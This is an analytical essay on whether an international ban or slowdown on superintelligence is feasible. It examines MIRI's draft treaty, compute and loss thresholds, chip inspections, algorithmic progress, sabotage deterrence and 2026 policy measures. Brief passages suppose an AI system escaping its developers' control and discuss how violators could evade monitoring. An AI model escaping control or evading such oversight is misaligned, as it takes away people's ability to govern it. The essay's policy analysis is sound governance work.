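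Goertzel and Pitt's 2012 argument implies that the right moment for a ban will never come, because AGI will look like ordinary software before a breakthrough and seem too valuable to give up afterwards. This assumes that people will find a breakthrough more attractive than frightening, but many people have so far found AI's progress both attractive and frightening. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supported the work. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, published a poll that month in which 64% of American adults wanted superhuman AI either delayed until scientists had proved it safe or never built. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks public support for limits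 is plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that most countries have little polling. Pollsters also rarely ask what people would give up for a ban.

Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first argument concerns feasibility. Someone who accepted the other two would oppose a halt even if every government could be trusted to keep it.

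China is the authoritarian state that matters most here. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Arms control specialists are mostly pessimistic about a joint halt too. Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail because inspectors would have to examine code, and Dumbacher expects no more than informal cooperation on AGI. Money is another obstacle. Maas found that developers abandon a technology more easily if it earns nothing during development, and AI already earns a great deal.

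### An agreement drafted in advance

Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement of fifteen articles that governments could adopt if they came to share MIRI's fear.

Article I forbids members from building superintelligence or doing anything that materially advances towards it. Article II defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so the agreement treats anyone who trains AI beyond its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

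Article III would put the system under an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Both would have to agree on every decision, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that handled day-to-day operations. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could therefore stop the other from loosening or tightening the limits.

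The limits themselves are in Article IV. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, and the drafters measure this work in arithmetic operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers disclose code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
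| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³, as further training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Anyone can download many of them, so the agreement would leave them in place and try only to prevent large improvements. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

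Articles V to VII cover chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100. Within 120 days, members would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it at a site open to inspection. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. They would have few factories to watch, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, which would give those countries a reason to join, as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did.

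Owners could keep running existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work to check that nobody was training new ones. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so inspectors could also require slow cables. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

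Articles VIII and IX restrict research, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with fewer operations. Members would ban or supervise work on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. The drafters think this is manageable because the leading companies together employ only about 5,000 researchers.

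Article X relies mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to catch secret projects, and members would offer the whistleblowers asylum. A member could also request an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, but the Executive Council would have to approve it unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter, since its members can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Perhaps neither government would accept a rule that strict, but the veto weakens the agreement in the two countries where it most needs to work.

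Article XI would give a government accused of a violation five days to explain itself. Article XII would then allow "protective actions". Members would normally try sanctions first, but could go on to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, even in a country that had never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

Article XIII provides for tests of permitted models, so that the technical body can tell when a limit needs lowering. Article XIV lets the council amend the agreement for all members. Under Article XV a member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so or being forced to.

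### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They write that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. They want a text ready in case leaders change their minds, and they describe a gradual route to an agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, hotlines and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. Later they would tell each other about large training runs in advance, and after that they would negotiate binding limits.

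They also concede that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement, that inspections could leak secrets, and that a government could use the monitoring against its own citizens. They consider these drawbacks less serious than the risk of human extinction, which they say many experts put at around 10%.

The drafters call their numerical limits best guesses, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. That uncertainty could also make governments less willing to keep the agreement. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, no group avoided catastrophe if it was unsure where catastrophe began.

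Nor are the drafters sure that inspectors could find every hidden group of chips. Their figures show how long groups of different sizes would need to reach the 10²⁴ limit. The same arithmetic gives the time for 10²⁶, a hundred times as much training:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Chance that others would find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Very good |
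| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Poor |

If danger begins at around 10²⁶ operations, a violator needs either a data centre visible to satellites or years of computing time. At around 10²⁴, a violator with 1,000 chips could finish in 12 days, probably before anyone noticed. Goertzel and Pitt thought AGI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons because it would leave no physical traces. That is true of small projects but not, for now, of the largest, which need huge amounts of electricity.

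A secret project would also need chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 1% of the lower figure would be enough for the 12-day run.

### How better algorithms weaken a computing limit

In early December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the state of the art. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's computing power and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs").

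Laws that apply only above 10²⁶ operations have a serious problem, because some of the most capable models fall below that threshold. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses it. McCandlish said that Anthropic had regarded the threshold as a starting point when it supported the law, and that since June the company had recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers.

The MIRI draft leaves a wider margin, since a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would exceed its limit almost a hundredfold. But that margin shrinks as algorithms improve, and researchers disagree about how fast they are improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, puts the yearly gain at about sixfold. MIRI Technical Governance Team's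 *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times. The threefold figure comes from data for 2012 to 2023 and covers only the first stage of training, while the 16 to 60 range covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages.

Suppose each rate continued. The table gives the time until 10²⁴ operations achieve what 10²⁶ achieve today, and how many operations of August 2025, when the drafters took stock of the field, 10²⁴ are already worth:

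| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁴ matches today's 10²⁶ | What 10²⁴ is already worth in August 2025 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2 × 10²⁶ |

The drafters chose a limit of 10²⁴ operations partly because it was just below the total of about 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Even at the slowest rate of improvement, a developer who obeyed the limit today could match that model. The limit on unmonitored chips would shrink too. If efficiency tripled every year, 16 H100s could do three years from now what takes more than 400 today, so inspectors would eventually have to look for single chips.

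These rates probably overstate what would happen under an agreement. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, and each year they have had more computing power for this. Developers of smaller models can also learn from larger ones, so catching up is easier than moving ahead. A ban on large training runs would reduce both advantages. McCandlish himself said that computing power remains an important basis for AI research.

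Still, a computing limit can last only if the research ban works, and that ban is far harder to enforce. A new training method can fit in a short file, which is harder to detect than the heat from a data centre. The drafters count about 5,000 researchers at the top companies and about 70,000 people at the main conferences, but a breakthrough might need only a handful of them.

The research also no longer depends only on people. When the drafters wrote in August 2025, they did not think existing models could contribute much to building better ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now describes AI systems beginning to automate more of that work. Inspectors would therefore have to check how people were using existing models, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that it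 would require more invasive controls. Chinese inspectors would have to see what American companies and government agencies use AI for, and Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that governments will refuse that kind of access.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that the disclosure refers only to "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That correction is fair, but it would give such agreements little extra time if the trend continues.

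### Limiting loss instead of computing power

AI companies have begun to discuss a limit that would not weaken as algorithms improved. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing it partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower loss means a better model, so each company would promise not to train a model below a set loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's figures.

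A developer with a better algorithm would reach the limit on loss with fewer operations, so nobody would need to keep lowering it. But Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore keep making its models more capable without crossing the limit. It could also cheat by training on the text that inspectors used to measure loss. Inspectors would also have to examine the model itself, which companies guard much more closely than the number of chips in a building.

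### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative that needs no treaty. They expect that a state whose rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI will sabotage the rival's project, by hacking it or, if that fails, by bombing its data centres. A state that foresees this has less reason to seek such a lead. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

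The feasibility objection has less force against deterrence by threatening to destroy a rival's data centres, because this can work without an agreement between governments. But each side has to know how close the other is to AGI, and outsiders did not know how much computing power even Anthropic was using. The threat also becomes less useful as algorithms improve, since an attacker can destroy a data centre but not a method that researchers have copied elsewhere. And an American or Chinese leader who bombed the other's data centres could start a nuclear war. A rival that doubts any leader would take that risk may keep developing AGI.

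Deterrence seems more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. Article XII of the MIRI draft includes a similar threat, but members would have agreed beforehand which acts justified an attack and promised not to retaliate against a measured one. Without those rules, a state could attack a rival's harmless data centre by mistake, or use superintelligence as a pretext for an attack.

### Why governments might change their minds

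Some advocates think governments will come to want a ban once they see that nobody would win the race. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that states are racing because they believe superintelligence would bring overwhelming power, and that this same belief gives them a reason to fear it. A state that built such a system first and lost control of it would gain nothing from winning.

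How far this persuades a government depends on how likely it thinks a loss of control would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner of the race gains 10 and the loser loses 10, but both countries lose 100 if control is lost. A government whose rival stays out then expects to gain from racing only if it puts the chance of losing control below about 9%. At 5% its expected gain is 4.5, and at 20% it expects to lose 12.

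If the rival is racing anyway, staying out does not remove the danger, so the government might as well compete unless a second project would make the race much more dangerous. At a 20% risk, both governments would therefore stay out if each trusted the other to, and both would race if neither did. This makes an agreement possible, but the two would still need verification because the argument gives them no reason to trust each other. Some leaders will also disagree with the 20% figure. Amodei once put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, according to Scher and colleagues, but he now writes that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

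#### Accidents as warnings

An accident might persuade leaders who have not been persuaded by arguments. The Cuban missile crisis came ten months before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and the Antarctic ozone hole helped produce the Montreal Protocol. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and did serious but limited harm, governments might accept rules that they reject today.

But an accident can also support a narrower response. Leaders might blame one careless company, or decide that their own country needs better AI to defend itself. Goertzel and Pitt's argument also applies, since an accident that showed how dangerous a system was would also show how powerful it was. Smaller incidents have not led to a ban so far. McCandlish mentioned one connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as an example of what a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss, and he proposed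 lowering the threshold.

The warning from an accident could also come too late. If the system that caused the accident was already dangerous, a ban on training would not be enough, and governments would have to control everyone who had a copy. The first serious accident could also be too severe to recover from. Campaigners can prepare a treaty in advance, but they can't count on a recoverable accident that is frightening enough to change policy.

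#### Job losses

Unemployment might create pressure for limits sooner. Most voters will never see a dangerous training run, but they would notice if AI took their jobs, and they could vote for politicians who promised to stop it. This challenges Goertzel and Pitt's assumption that AI's benefits will look too great to refuse, because the benefits may go mainly to people other than those who lose their jobs. Scher and colleagues note that some people might support a halt because of unemployment even if they don't fear losing control of AI.

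Workers who fear for their jobs may not ask for a ban on superintelligence, though. They could demand that employers keep human staff, or that governments tax AI companies and pay compensation, and either would let training continue. Strikes also lose force when an employer can replace the strikers with software. A government that restricted AI to protect jobs would still worry about a rival that did not, so the rival would need to face similar labour unrest at the same time. Democracies would probably feel the pressure more than China. That might make an American government more willing to negotiate, but it could also make Beijing more confident that it could win by waiting.

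### How an agreement would end

Governments may be more willing to stop developing advanced AI if they know when they can start again. Finke examined several earlier agreements, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set conditions for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early. An AI agreement needs conditions for ending it, because most of its supporters want to build advanced AI eventually.

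Finke judges possible conditions for lifting a ban by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. These aims conflict. A fixed date is clear, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and companies would spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict, and companies would try to influence it.

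Finke recommends a pause for a fixed period, followed by conditions for resuming. A new organisation, set up when the agreement starts, would write those conditions during the pause. This lets governments begin without first agreeing on what would count as safe, but it also postpones a dispute that could be worse later, when some countries might have much more to gain from resuming.

Finke's terms would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider built one. The MIRI draft would require members that withdraw to give 12 months' notice and surrender chips. Finke's terms are easier to accept, but a government that could leave in four months with its data centres intact would give up little by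 joining. Countries near Russia left the landmine ban with six months' notice when they came to want the weapons.

### Slowing down under inspection

Amodei rejects a halt but wants to slow development. Earlier in the autumn of 2026 he called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, with nearly the same access as employees, and for democratic governments to work with industry to manage the pace of development. He also wanted cooperation with China on safety while the United States kept its controls on chip exports. In November he outlined American legislation that included a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

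Anthropic has proposed three measurements that evaluators could check: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These would make an American slowdown easier to verify, but only for people the company lets in, and Beijing has no reason to trust evaluators invited by an American company. Beijing may also object to slowing down while export controls keep it behind, just as it has objected to a nuclear freeze while other countries' arsenals are larger than its own.

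Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Amodei's plan does not go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

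That plan limits what the United States would lose if the attempt failed, since it could start again before it lost its lead. But China would know this, and could stall for seven months and then refuse. A pause might also convince Chinese officials that the United States was afraid, which they could see as a reason to negotiate or as a chance to get ahead.

Voluntary restraint has been rare even among people who ask for it. The research group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year, despite Amodei's calls to slow down (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Anthropic can reply that slowing down alone would only let competitors pass it, which is the problem a binding rule would solve.

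### What governments and companies have accepted so far

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. The accord promises internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

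| Measure | Date | Strict or weak | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Weak: binding, but sets no limit on capability | In force |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Calls for a strict ban but binds nobody | Petition |
| MIRI's draft agreement | November 2025 | Strict, except for the two vetoes | No government has adopted it |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Weak | Signed by six companies |
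| US–China incident hotline | September 2026 | Weak | First steps taken |
| OpenAI's common limits | November 2026 | Weak unless governments enforce them | Proposal |
| Amodei's outline for legislation | November 2026 | Possibly strict, but only within the United States | Proposal |
| Lifland's pause and negotiated slowdown | December 2026 | Strict if China accepts verification | Proposal |

Governments and companies have so far accepted only weak measures, as the feasibility objection predicts. Some of these could still lead to stronger ones. A hotline is among the first steps in MIRI's gradual plan, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic could develop methods that a treaty would need.

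A gradual approach worked for the ozone layer, but CFCs did not become easier to make in secret while governments negotiated. Governments took five years to get from the Vienna Convention, which limited nothing, to an agreement to end CFCs. If they took as long to get from the White House accord to a strict limit on AI, and algorithms improved only threefold each year, 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, would by then achieve what takes more than 2 × 10²⁶ today. That limit would then allow models more capable than most of those Anthropic released in 2026.
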